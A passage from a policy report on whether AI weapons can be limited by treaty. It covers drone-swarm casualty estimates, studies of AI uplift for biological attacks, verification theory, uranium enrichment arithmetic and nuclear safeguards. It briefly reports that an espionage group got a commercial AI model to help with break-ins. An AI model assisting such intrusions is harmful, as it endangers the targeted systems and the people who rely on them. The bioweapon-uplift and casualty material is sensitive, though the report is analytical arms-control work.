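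Nuclear weapons have killed on this scale with far less effort. Kallenborn puts the death toll from the single bomb dropped on Hiroshima at between 90,000 and 146,000, including about 20,000 soldiers. Partial defences also help much more against drones than against nuclear weapons, which is the main reason to doubt that drones will soon match nuclear weapons. Stopping nine drones in ten saves roughly nine victims in ten, but a country that stops nine nuclear warheads in ten may still lose a city.

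### A fleet that someone else already owns

An attacker who seized an existing fleet, or fed it false orders, could skip building and delivering the weapons. Russell lists the risk that hackers might turn autonomous weapons against their owners once a war had started among the common practical objections to them. He says military planners already take the danger seriously.

Kyle Bogosian, a former artilleryman who defended autonomous weapons on an effective-altruism forum in 2017, thought the worry was exaggerated. He argued that fighter jets and power plants also run on electronics, and that anyone able to change the coordinates in a guided bomb could already kill many civilians, but this rarely happens because military equipment is hard to reach and well protected. He added that a machine intelligent enough to replace a soldier would be as suspicious of strange orders as a soldier is. That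 last claim now looks weak, given how readily the espionage group of 2025 got a commercial AI model to work on break-ins. His point about access is stronger, although an intruder could attack a whole fleet through one place if all its software comes from a single source.

Seized fleets would have to be large to reach the threshold directly. The army described at the start of this report has ten thousand strike drones. If half reached their targets and each of those killed two people, because military warheads are bigger, 10,000 people would die. But many of the drones would be too far away to reach any city, or stored in crates without batteries or warheads, where a false order would have no effect.

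The indirect danger may be greater. A fleet that attacked a nuclear power because of false orders or a false alarm could start a war its owner never wanted. Aguirre calculates that if autonomous weapons made nuclear war a tenth more likely, the expected number of additional deaths would be between 500,000 and 150 million. The range is wide because the inputs are uncertain, including the chance of such a war over the next few decades, which Aguirre puts at anywhere from 0.5 to 20 per cent. Bogosian expected the opposite effect, because governments can pay compensation for destroyed machines but not for dead soldiers. Neither had evidence from an actual crisis between two automated forces.

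### Help with biological, chemical and cyber attack

General AI models might contribute to mass killing by helping people learn to make other weapons. Biological weapons are the most worrying case because an infection can spread, so a small release could in principle kill far more people than it first reached. The casualty sum therefore no longer applies. But, as with chemical weapons, somebody still has to produce and release the agent.

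In studies of how much AI helps beginners, the results depend on whether the task is done on a computer or in a laboratory. In an exercise that RAND published in January 2024, teams planned a biological attack with or without a chatbot, and expert judges found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. By early 2026, a study from Scale AI and SecureBio had found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices without them, and that they often beat experts.

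In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to work with viruses. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the core series of tasks, against nearly 7 per cent of the others, which is not a meaningful difference. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but that could also be chance. The models used are now well over a year old, so the trial may understate what a novice could do today. It is still the most direct evidence that access to a model that answers questions well does not quickly make a novice competent in the laboratory.

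Chemical weapons do not spread from person to person, so the death toll depends much more on the quantity used. Armies in the First World War killed about 90,000 people with gas, but this took years and whole chemical industries. Wind, temperature and humidity also make the effects hard to predict, and Kallenborn notes that chemical and biological weapons rarely cause the casualties they could in theory.

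A cyberattack needs no laboratory, but it can kill only by disrupting or damaging something else, such as a hospital, a power grid or a chemical plant. No publicly known cyberattack has killed people on anything near a catastrophic scale. To do so, an attacker would have to keep essential services down over a wide area for so long that huge numbers of people died before repair crews could restore them. Better AI models make it easier to break into these systems, but may also help defenders recover.

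### Which routes meet the definition

Small autonomous weapons could meet the definition of catastrophic if a state had built about a hundred thousand of them, could bring them close to an unprepared city, and could expect around half to get through. None of these conditions requires a scientific breakthrough, but the targeting software would have to work at a scale nobody has tried, and the state would have to want to massacre civilians. If the state already owned the drones for ordinary military use, it might need only a software update to turn them into such a weapon. This is the version of premise 3 that should worry treaty negotiators most. However, the update would be dangerous only because of the stockpile, which inspectors might find.

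A terrorist group would need just as many armed drones, so it would have to buy or steal them from a state. If hackers seized a fleet, the death toll would also depend on how many armed drones were within reach of people, unless the attack provoked a wider war.

A civilian AI model would most plausibly meet the definition through biological weapons, because a small quantity can be enough. The attacker would also have to do the laboratory work, and the 2025 trial suggests that most novices could not, even with help. A trained biologist would already have much of the necessary skill, and trials on novices do not measure how much AI would help a biologist.

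## Why some dual-use technologies can be limited by treaty and others cannot

Premise 4 is that arms control depends on distinguishing weapons from other things and counting them. Inspectors could do this if states let them look inside anything suspicious, but states seldom do. Their reasons for refusing help show which AI technologies a treaty might be able to limit.

### What an inspection gives away

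States spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016. Rivals could often keep the same balance of power for less money by agreeing to arm less, yet they rarely do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the usual explanation, each side's fear that the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete because a state can calm that fear by opening its territory to inspection. But an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

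A treaty therefore requires inspections that reveal enough that they would probably detect cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side gains a dangerous military advantage. If no level of access meets both conditions, the two sides will keep arming even though a treaty would leave both better off.

Coe and Vaynman express the first condition as an inequality. In slightly simplified notation, a state tempted to arm in secret will keep its promise if

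δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds within one round of the game, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the treaty creates, G is what a state gains by becoming newly armed instead of being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The factor δ, which is below 1, makes future gains and losses count for less than present ones. The left side is what a cheating state risks losing, and the right side is what it hopes to gain.

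Suppose, for illustration, that S is 10, G is 50, k is 1 and λ is 0.1, and ignore δ. The treaty then holds if the rival would catch at least one attempt in three. If λ is 0.5 instead, half of all attempts succeed within a single round, and cheating is worthwhile even if the rival catches every attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. Coe and Vaynman assume short rounds and a small λ, so that a rival has time to react. A software update that converts a whole drone fleet in an afternoon would violate that assumption, and better detection would not solve the problem.

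Inspections raise τ, but they also worsen the inspected state's prospects in a war. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War because it thought the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein's government, not because it had weapons to hide. They find the same trade-off in the arms competition between the world wars and in almost every arms negotiation of the Cold War. These three cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

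*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites and AI can make it easier both to check compliance with a treaty and to spy, so a state may have more reason to refuse their use.

### Distinguishability and integration

The trade-off is much harsher for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, trace the difference to two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on four attributes:

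- **Physical traits.** A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, but the same microbe can serve medical research or a weapon.
- **Development path.** Some military and civilian versions need different equipment and techniques, while others come off the same production line.
- **Deployment.** Armed forces may keep or operate the technology in ways that civilians do not, such as putting rockets in underground silos.
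- **Speed of conversion.** The longer it takes to turn the civilian version into a weapon, the more time other states have to notice.

Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It depends on the technology's range of uses and its marginal cost, since people adopt cheap technologies more widely. Vaynman and Volpe score military and civilian integration separately.

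A treaty needs more inspection when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, and each inspection reveals more when the technology is highly integrated into a country's military and economy. An inspector checking for armed drones at a civilian drone factory could also learn how many military drones the country could build in wartime, and perhaps how its best commercial power systems work. An inspector at a nuclear power station, by contrast, learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft.

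Scoring each of the two properties as high or low gives four zones. The last column shows the number of cases in which states reached some kind of agreement or victors imposed one.

| Zone | Military and civilian uses | Integration | Expected result | Cases with an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Easy to tell apart | Low | Few obstacles | 2 of 2 |
| Detection constraint | Hard to tell apart | Low | Treaties with intrusive inspections or a narrow scope | 3 of 6 |
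| Disclosure constraint | Easy to tell apart | High | Treaties that rely on spying or restricted inspections | 16 of 16 |
| Dead zone | Hard to tell apart | High | Almost no treaties | 1 of 5 |

### What the record shows

To test the scheme, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. They counted five of these twice because the technologies had changed so much over time, which made 29 episodes. They scored each episode, looked for attempts to limit the technology, and examined whether problems with detection or disclosure had shaped the result.

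Most of the episodes, including those involving warships, aircraft, tanks and artillery, fall under the disclosure constraint. States could usually limit these weapons by watching from a distance or by letting inspectors into only certain places. Nuclear and chemical technology fall under the detection constraint, and states accepted intrusive inspections to limit them.

Premise 4 is therefore too strong. A civilian enrichment plant can look the same as a military one, but states have managed to control nuclear technology by inspecting facilities. On this evidence, treaties fail when a technology is both widespread and hard for outsiders to identify as civilian or military.

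The dead zone contains cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. Among these, states agreed on a treaty only for biological weapons, and its drafters deliberately left out verification. The Soviet Union then violated it in ways that other states struggled to detect. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that the United States accepted a weak agreement because it saw little military use for biological weapons and assumed the Soviet Union had little reason to cheat.

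Vaynman and Volpe scored the episodes themselves, judging that 23 strongly support their theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. Some of these ratings are generous. They count motor vehicles as strong support because no treaty limits them, although the summary of results records no attempt to negotiate one. They also define "agreement" broadly, including limits that victors imposed on defeated countries and export controls such as the 1987 arrangement on missiles and large drones.

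Chemical and biological technology expose a deeper weakness in the scores. Both have scored the same since the 1950s: hard to distinguish, little used by armed forces, and widely used by industry. Yet chemical weapons sit in the detection zone and biological weapons in the dead zone. The researchers attribute the difference to whether military or commercial concerns mattered more in the negotiations. Chemical companies had fewer secrets left to protect by the 1990s and eventually accepted inspections, while biotechnology companies fought them. This explanation is plausible, but nobody could have derived it from the scores alone. It also suggests that the attitude of AI companies could matter as much as the technology.

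Technologies that changed zones offer better evidence, because the same two rivals negotiated over them before and after the change.

### Long-range rockets

In the early space age, a country could have stockpiled missiles by calling them space rockets, because a space rocket was often a missile with a different payload. The Soviet Union launched its first satellite, Sputnik, on a modified R-7 missile, and modified Atlas missiles carried early American space capsules. In 1962 American intelligence analysts knew where the main Soviet space facilities were, but reported that the space and missile programmes "used the same boosters and launching facilities".

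This problem shaped the American proposal of 1964 to freeze the number of long-range missiles. According to Vaynman and Volpe, each side would have had to declare every factory that made missiles or space rockets, announce all launches, let observers examine each rocket beforehand, and explain its plans for every space booster. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections. American officials also had private doubts, because inspectors might learn sensitive details of American warheads.

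By the early 1970s, space rockets and long-range missiles had become different in design and use. Space agencies wanted to lift heavier loads, so they built larger rockets, filled them with liquid fuel on the pad and launched them from well-known sites after days of preparation. Armed forces wanted missiles that could survive an attack and launch at short notice, so they put them in hardened silos or on mobile launchers and increasingly used solid fuel, which can be stored inside the missile. In 1971, American analysts could easily tell Soviet missiles from space rockets. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and it and the Soviet Union agreed on their first limits on long-range missiles.

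Reconnaissance satellites had also improved, the two arsenals were closer in size, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened both governments. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the analysts of 1971 credited the differences between the rockets, not better cameras. That is good evidence that the differences mattered, but it doesn't show that they would have been enough alone, since telling a silo from a launch pad still required a good enough satellite.

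The separation may not last. Iran has launched a satellite rocket from a mobile launcher, and in 2022 it tested a solid-fuelled one.

### Anti-satellite weapons

Early satellites each had one or two functions, which their orbits and radio signals usually revealed. In 1969 an American intelligence analyst found that public information was often enough to identify a Soviet spacecraft's type. The United States was confident enough in its own monitoring to sign the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, even though the treaty had no provision for inspections.

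During the 1970s engineers built spacecraft that could manoeuvre close to one another and dock. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. Satellites also spread into ordinary warfare and commerce, where they guided weapons, carried communications and helped shipping companies. As a result, space technology moved from the best zone for arms control to the worst in little more than a decade.

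The United States and the Soviet Union discussed limits on anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79 and again in the 1980s. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, which had not yet flown, among the banned weapons. Some Soviet analysts feared that it could attack satellites or drop a nuclear bomb on Moscow. The Americans refused because they considered it a civilian vehicle, but they struggled to devise a way for the Soviet Union to verify this. The Americans had a similar fear about Soviet spacecraft, since those that practised docking could have been practising attacks.

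In a 1984 report to Congress, President Reagan's administration said a full ban on anti-satellite weapons would be "impossible to verify", because spacecraft built for other purposes could serve as weapons. It added that letting the Soviet Union examine American space systems could "create an unacceptable risk" to secret information. These objections match the two sides of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting a state's security.

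The rival explanation, worsening relations, fits the first round of talks badly. Vaynman and Volpe note that those talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. In June of that year, the same two governments had signed a second treaty on long-range missiles, which they could distinguish from space rockets. The evidence from the 1980s is weaker, because the missile defences Reagan announced plans for in 1983, some of them to be based in space, gave his officials other reasons to dislike a ban.

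The problem has since become more common. A British-led spacecraft launched in 2018 tested a net and a harpoon for clearing debris from orbit, and either could also catch a working satellite.

### Drones, data centres, chips and weights

Vaynman and Volpe scored drones in full and gave quick scores to semiconductors and high-performance computers as examples of technologies they had left out. They rated all three as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. The table applies their six attributes to four technologies that a treaty on AI weapons might cover, including two they did not score.

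| Attribute | Small drone | AI data centre | AI chip | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical traits | Often the same apart from the payload | Large and visible, but the building does not show its use | Small and identical in either use | A file with no shape of its own |
| Development path | Shared designs and parts | Same chips, cooling and power equipment | Same factories | Mostly the same training |
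| Deployment | Similar for patrols and deliveries | One site can serve both | Same racks and servers | Same servers |
| Speed of conversion | Days if it needs a payload, minutes if already armed | Minutes, by loading another job | Minutes | Seconds for a new request, hours or days for retraining |
| Range of uses | Wide | Wide | Very wide | Very wide |
| Marginal cost | Low | Very high for the largest | High for the best, low for most | Almost nothing per copy |

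Small drones entered the dead zone recently. Until 2006 drones were almost entirely military, and a Predator, with its long range and large support crew, was unlike anything a civilian owned. That year the American aviation regulator issued its first commercial drone licence, and by 2019 it had issued more than 1.1 million. Vaynman and Volpe's account ends in 2020, and Ukraine has since strengthened their case by converting fertiliser-spreading drones into bombers.

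Vaynman and Volpe's scheme is less useful for a drone that already carries a warhead, because nobody would mistake it for a civilian machine. An inspector would want to know whether the drone waits for a human to approve its target. The drone is military either way, so distinguishability in their sense doesn't capture the difference. The trade-off between detection and disclosure still applies, because anyone allowed to read the targeting software might learn how to fool it.

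Data centres are easier to find than the other three. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls a large training cluster "a physical industrial installation". But finding a cluster does not reveal what it is used for, because the same cluster may run permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

A monitor checking a single training run might ask how many chips the site holds, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are working on. Daley warns that the answers could reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks lie and which sites support national security. The largest clusters are so expensive that few organisations can build them, which eases the problem a little. Inspecting a cluster used only for training would also reveal less about a country's other activities, because its role would be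 narrower than that of data centres in general.

Inspectors could count AI chips, but a count alone would not tell them what the chips were doing.

Model weights are the hardest to limit by treaty, and inspecting them carries an unusual risk. An inspector could leave with a copy of the weights, and so with the whole capability, whereas an inspector at a missile base cannot leave with a missile. Tests that let outsiders query a model without copying it would reduce that risk, but they would show only how the tested copy behaved that day.

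### How far the pessimism about AI reaches

Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges". They state this view briefly at the end of their article, without a case study to support it. Two features of their work limit how far it applies.

The dataset excludes components that cannot be weapons by themselves, such as microprocessors. No treaty limits most of these components, so including them would have made the results look better. The researchers left them out partly because states had little to gain from limiting them. The absence of past treaties on chips is therefore weak evidence about whether a treaty could work now, when some governments see a danger in large concentrations of chips. States have also controlled a weapon by controlling one of its ingredients. The nuclear episode in the dataset covers the capacity to produce fissile material, the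 explosive core of a bomb, and inspectors visit plants that make it.

Vaynman and Volpe's pessimistic passage is also about military AI systems. They argue that any signs of military purpose would be hidden in source code, and that states would refuse to show their algorithms for fear of exposing other weapons and products. This is convincing for a drone's targeting software and for model weights, but less so for an agreement that applies regardless of purpose.

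Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a certain size. A monitor would need to know how much computing took place, but not whether the result would have military or civilian uses. Basing the rule on size rather than use avoids the hardest part of the detection problem, but leaves much of the disclosure problem and does not restrict what people later do with the finished model. Training methods also improve, so a run below the threshold could eventually produce a model that the agreement was meant to cover.

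For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe recommend rules on behaviour instead of limits on possession. Other states would watch for the effects of an attack and would not have to search for the ability to carry one out. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that states could then respond only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable for a drone strike that kills three people, but much less so for the kind of attack in premise 3, where the first violation could kill tens of thousands.

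### Whether design could move AI out of the dead zone

No technology in the dataset has left the dead zone. Biotechnology, drones and space technology all entered it from zones more favorable to arms control as their civilian uses multiplied. Rockets improved their position, but they started in a zone where integration was already low. There is therefore little precedent for redesigning AI to make it easier to limit by treaty.

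A government could still make inspection easier by keeping its largest training clusters separate from military and intelligence work, so that inspectors could visit them without seeing anything else. This would copy the separation of silos from launch pads. It would be expensive because the armed forces would need their own computing sites, and a rival would still wonder what happened there.

Equipment could also limit what a monitor learns. Daley proposes requiring "filterability": it should be technically possible to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what the monitor collected and kept. For example, chips might produce cryptographic proof of how much work they had done without revealing the work. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley considers it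 conjecture that the method would work against a hostile state.

For armed drones, slowing their conversion into autonomous weapons may be more practical than hiding secrets. A treaty could ban armed drones from carrying processors powerful enough to recognise targets, so that a software update alone could not make them autonomous. But armies also want those processors to help drones navigate under jamming, so they would have to give up a useful capability.

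Model weights offer the fewest options for treaty control. While a developer keeps them inside a guarded data centre, any inspection of the site would also cover them, but once they are published, inspecting the site would no longer cover every copy.

AI also lacks the incentives that separated missiles from space rockets. Militaries and space agencies each got better rockets by developing their own designs, which happened to make arms control easier. With AI, militaries save money by using civilian technology, as Russia did when it put an Nvidia computer in an attack drone. Governments that wanted military AI to be distinguishable from civilian AI would have to pay extra for it, probably for years before they knew whether a rival would do the same.

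## The comparison with nuclear weapons

Many proposals for AI treaties draw on nuclear history, because states have kept limits on nuclear technology for more than half a century even though its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. How much of this history applies to AI depends on how the nuclear limits work.

### From reactor fuel to bomb material

Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238, which cannot. Most power stations use uranium enriched to about 5 per cent uranium-235, while bomb designers prefer about 93 per cent. The physicist Holdren explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* that centrifuges can produce both. They spin uranium gas at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more, which pushes the heavier molecules towards the wall. Each machine enriches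 the gas only slightly, so a plant passes it through hundreds or thousands of them.

Engineers measure this sorting in separative work units. If a plant turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of enriched product and T kilograms of waste, the work is

W = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)]

Here p, t and f are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, waste and feed. V is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either direction, so W measures how much purer the outputs are than the feed. No uranium disappears, so the plant needs F = P(p − t)/(f − t) kilograms of feed.

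If the feed is natural uranium and the waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235, making a kilogram of 5 per cent fuel takes 11.75 kilograms of feed and leaves 10.75 kilograms of waste. The work is therefore W = 2.650 + 10.75 × 5.771 − 11.75 × 4.885, or about 7.3 units. Making a kilogram of uranium enriched to 93 per cent takes about 202 units, which the table splits into stages.

| Stage | Uranium entering the stage | Work | Share of total work done by the end |
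|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% to 5% | 232 kg | 144 units | 71% |
| 5% to 60% | 19.7 kg | 53 units | 97% |
| 60% to 93% | 1.6 kg | 5 units | 100% |

A country that has made reactor fuel has therefore done nearly three quarters of the enrichment for a bomb. Most of the work comes early because that is when the plant handles the most uranium. By the time the uranium reaches 5 per cent enrichment, the plant has discarded 212 of the original 232 kilograms.

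About 2,900 modern centrifuges can supply a large reactor with the 20,000 kilograms of fuel it needs each year. Holdren calculates that they could instead enrich natural uranium for roughly 15 to 30 bombs a year, depending on the design. Starting from finished fuel would be much faster. A bomb with 25 kilograms of 93 per cent uranium would take about 1,450 more units of enrichment work, which the same plant could in theory do in under four days. In practice, its operators would probably have to rearrange the connections between centrifuges first, and someone would still have to make the weapon. Holdren cites estimates that this last step would take Iran a month to a year.

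Before American air strikes in June 2025, Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to a leaked report by international inspectors. Holdren calculates that further enrichment could make it into enough material for 11 to 14 bombs. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimates that reaching 90 per cent would take only about 1 per cent of the work Iran had already done. Holdren's figures imply nearly 3 per cent, partly because he assumes enrichment to a higher level.

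### Counting the material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, does not have to work out what a government intends. Its inspectors mainly check whether any material is missing. A plant reports its stocks and every delivery and shipment, and the inspectors compare those records with what they measure:

unaccounted material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

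A small difference may be a measurement error, so the agency needs to know how much missing material would matter. It uses a threshold called the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* lists the current values, including 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20 per cent or above). For less enriched uranium, the threshold is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. A large reactor's annual fuel contains about 1,000 kilograms of uranium-235, so inspectors would have to notice if about a thirteenth of it disappeared.

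Inspectors also have to detect a diversion in time. The International Atomic Energy Agency sets a maximum period between a diversion and its detection, which is shorter for material that needs less work to become a bomb. Its traditional goal is about a month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and about a year for low-enriched uranium.

The safeguards system has weaknesses. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American advocacy group, that the significant quantities set for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high. Measurement errors also grow with the size of the plant. At a plant that handled 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a 1 per cent error would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors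 therefore rely on seals and cameras as well as the accounts.

Nuclear inspectors also cannot account for material they don't know about. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the International Atomic Energy Agency applied its checks, known as safeguards, in 190 states that year but concluded for only 75 that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For 61 others with equally broad inspection agreements, it could confirm this only for the material they had declared.

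Even after successful detection, other governments must decide how to respond. Inspectors had measured Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and other governments eventually responded with military force. In May 2026, during another war, Holdren wrote that the public could not know how much of that uranium Iran could still reach.

Nuclear safeguards work as well as they do because every nuclear bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which inspectors can weigh. Inspectors can therefore detect that material has been diverted without first deciding which centrifuges are military.

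### Inspections between rivals

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, with James McKeon, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of nuclear verification that proposals for AI often blur together. IAEA safeguards are checks within a country to establish that its civilian nuclear programme really is civilian. In arms-control verification, rivals check each other's compliance with limits both have accepted. This can involve very intrusive visits, as under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, or be done entirely from a distance, as with the worldwide network of sensors that detects nuclear tests.

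The states that most need to reassure each other about advanced AI are probably the United States and China. An "IAEA for AI" would copy the IAEA's safeguards, which do not cover either country's nuclear arsenal. An agreement between the two would have more in common with the Cold War treaties on missiles and nuclear tests. Panda and McKeon write that politics, more than technology, has been the main obstacle to verifying such treaties, and they expect the same for AI.

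The Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations in 1946, would have created a single international authority to control nuclear raw materials and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were running, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) brings together two accounts of why the Baruch Plan failed. Zaidi and Dafoe point to rising Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They warn that an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead will look just as unfair to its rivals.

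By the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Distant instruments could detect most explosions in the air, under water or in space, but a small underground test could look like an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. They had once asked for about 20 visits a year, but by early 1963 they would accept seven. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suspected that inspectors would spy and offered no more than three.

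The four extra visits would have improved the chance of catching a secret test. Suppose that 100 tremors a year looked suspicious and inspectors chose among them at random. Three visits would catch a single secret test 3 per cent of the time, and seven visits 7 per cent. If ten of the tremors were secret tests, the chance of catching at least one would be about 27 per cent with three visits and 53 per cent with seven. But the American and Soviet governments gave up far more by failing to settle the difference. In August 1963 they and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground, and more than a thousand underground tests followed. American and Soviet scientists did not measure explosions at each other's test sites until 1988.

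The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed, partly because it asked less of the strongest states. In a paper published in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Panda describes it as a bargain in three parts:

- States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them.
- In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and they accept inspections to show that their use of it stays peaceful.
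- The states that had tested a bomb before 1967 agree to work towards disarmament.

Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only when the two superpowers could each destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. They see no comparable understanding between the main AI powers yet.

Nuclear arms control is in poor shape in 2026. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019, and New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, reports that the United States, Russia and China all want to upgrade their arsenals, including by deploying more long-range weapons. Safeguards on civilian material have outlasted these limits, but Panda thinks the bargain behind them is also under stress.

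### Where AI resembles nuclear technology and where it differs

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Advanced chips |
| Detectability | Radioactive material, and explosions that others can measure | Visible data centres, but hidden work inside them |
| Copying | Every bomb needs more material | Another copy of a model costs almost nothing |
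| Private ownership | States own the weapons and the material for them | Companies build most leading models |
| Civilian value | Mainly electricity and medicine | Uses across most of the economy |
| Agreement on the danger | Broad since Hiroshima | Disputed |
| Whether a lead lasts | Four years for the American monopoly | Uncertain, and rivals can copy much of the progress |

**Scarce input.** In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) see only one fortunate similarity between AI and nuclear weapons, which is that both depend on physical inputs. An advanced model needs advanced chips, just as a bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium. They estimate that the United States and China have more than two thirds of the world's AI computing power. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison. One Taiwanese company makes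 most of the best chips, using machines from one Dutch company, but smugglers have still brought large numbers of the chips into China, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own.

The article exaggerates the contrast when it says nuclear technology depends on finite raw materials found in only a few places. Many countries have uranium ore. Bomb material is scarce mainly because it is hard to make, which is also true of advanced chips.

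Panda's objection that "fissile material is not compute" is harder to answer. Physics determines roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs. Nobody can say similarly how many chips a dangerous model needs, because the data, the training method and the model's design also matter. If better methods halved the necessary compute every year, a limit that was right today would be eight times too high in three years. The experts who dispute the IAEA's quantities are also arguing about a factor of eight, but the physics behind those quantities does not change.

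**Detectability.** Chips are not radioactive, so inspectors can't find hidden ones with a radiation detector. A dangerous new model might also appear without any sign as clear as a nuclear explosion. Even when American aircraft collected radioactive traces of the first Soviet bomb in 1949, analysts disagreed about what had caused them, and President Truman seems to have remained sceptical for years. Hatz cites a more hopeful study by Baker, who argues that verification for AI could become no harder than the nuclear problems states have already solved, provided they concentrate on hardware and prepare the methods early.

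**Copying.** The scientists who built the first bomb knew that no single secret would keep other countries from making their own. Ord, another researcher in Hatz's review, notes that Soviet spies penetrated the project despite its strict security. But using a stolen bomb design still required a country with the industry to make plutonium, while using a model's copied weights requires only enough computers to run them. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, notes that export controls have worked far worse for software and data than for physical goods. Of all the differences between AI and nuclear weapons, this is the biggest problem for limiting AI by counting things.

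**Private ownership.** Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. Private ownership complicates a treaty but does not rule one out, since private companies also run nuclear power stations under IAEA safeguards in countries such as Japan. The bigger problem is that governments would have to make AI companies comply, whereas they ran the bomb programmes themselves and could decide to stop them.

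**Civilian value.** Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, so most countries could live without it, and a country that gave up nuclear weapons could still have nuclear power. AI is much more widely useful, so the leading countries have more to offer in a bargain. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Hatz describes, would share the benefits of AI among members while restricting what non-members could buy. But a country can't give up only the military uses of a general-purpose model, so one that agreed not to have the most capable models would also lose their civilian benefits.

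**Agreement on the danger.** The bombing of Hiroshima showed everyone what nuclear weapons could do. Panda thinks AI may never have such a moment and may instead spread as electricity and aviation did, with effects that build up over years. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's security centre, CISAC, warns that treating AI as a sudden nuclear attack could bring back the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous. Shared alarm also does not by itself bring agreement. The Baruch Plan failed soon after Hiroshima, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took another two decades.

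AI Frontiers observes that even a crude, old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, so whether a country has one at all matters most, whereas the value of AI rises more gradually with performance. Once both superpowers could survive an attack and destroy the other, extra warheads added little security, so both gave up little by accepting a cap. Klyman and Piliero think the advantages of AI do not level off like this. If they are right, each side will always have a reason to build the next model, and a freeze will always favour whoever is ahead when it starts.

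### Whether the analogy is worth using

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorted them into four subjects: the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. She argues that people can learn about AI from nuclear history even where the two technologies differ.

The nuclear comparison supplies concepts for thinking about AI. For example, Stafford and colleagues combined the logic of nuclear arms races with that of patent races, and found that spending on safety can increase the danger if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner. Failures such as the Baruch Plan serve as warnings. Ambitious ideas also become easier to discuss once people know that governments seriously considered something similar in 1946.

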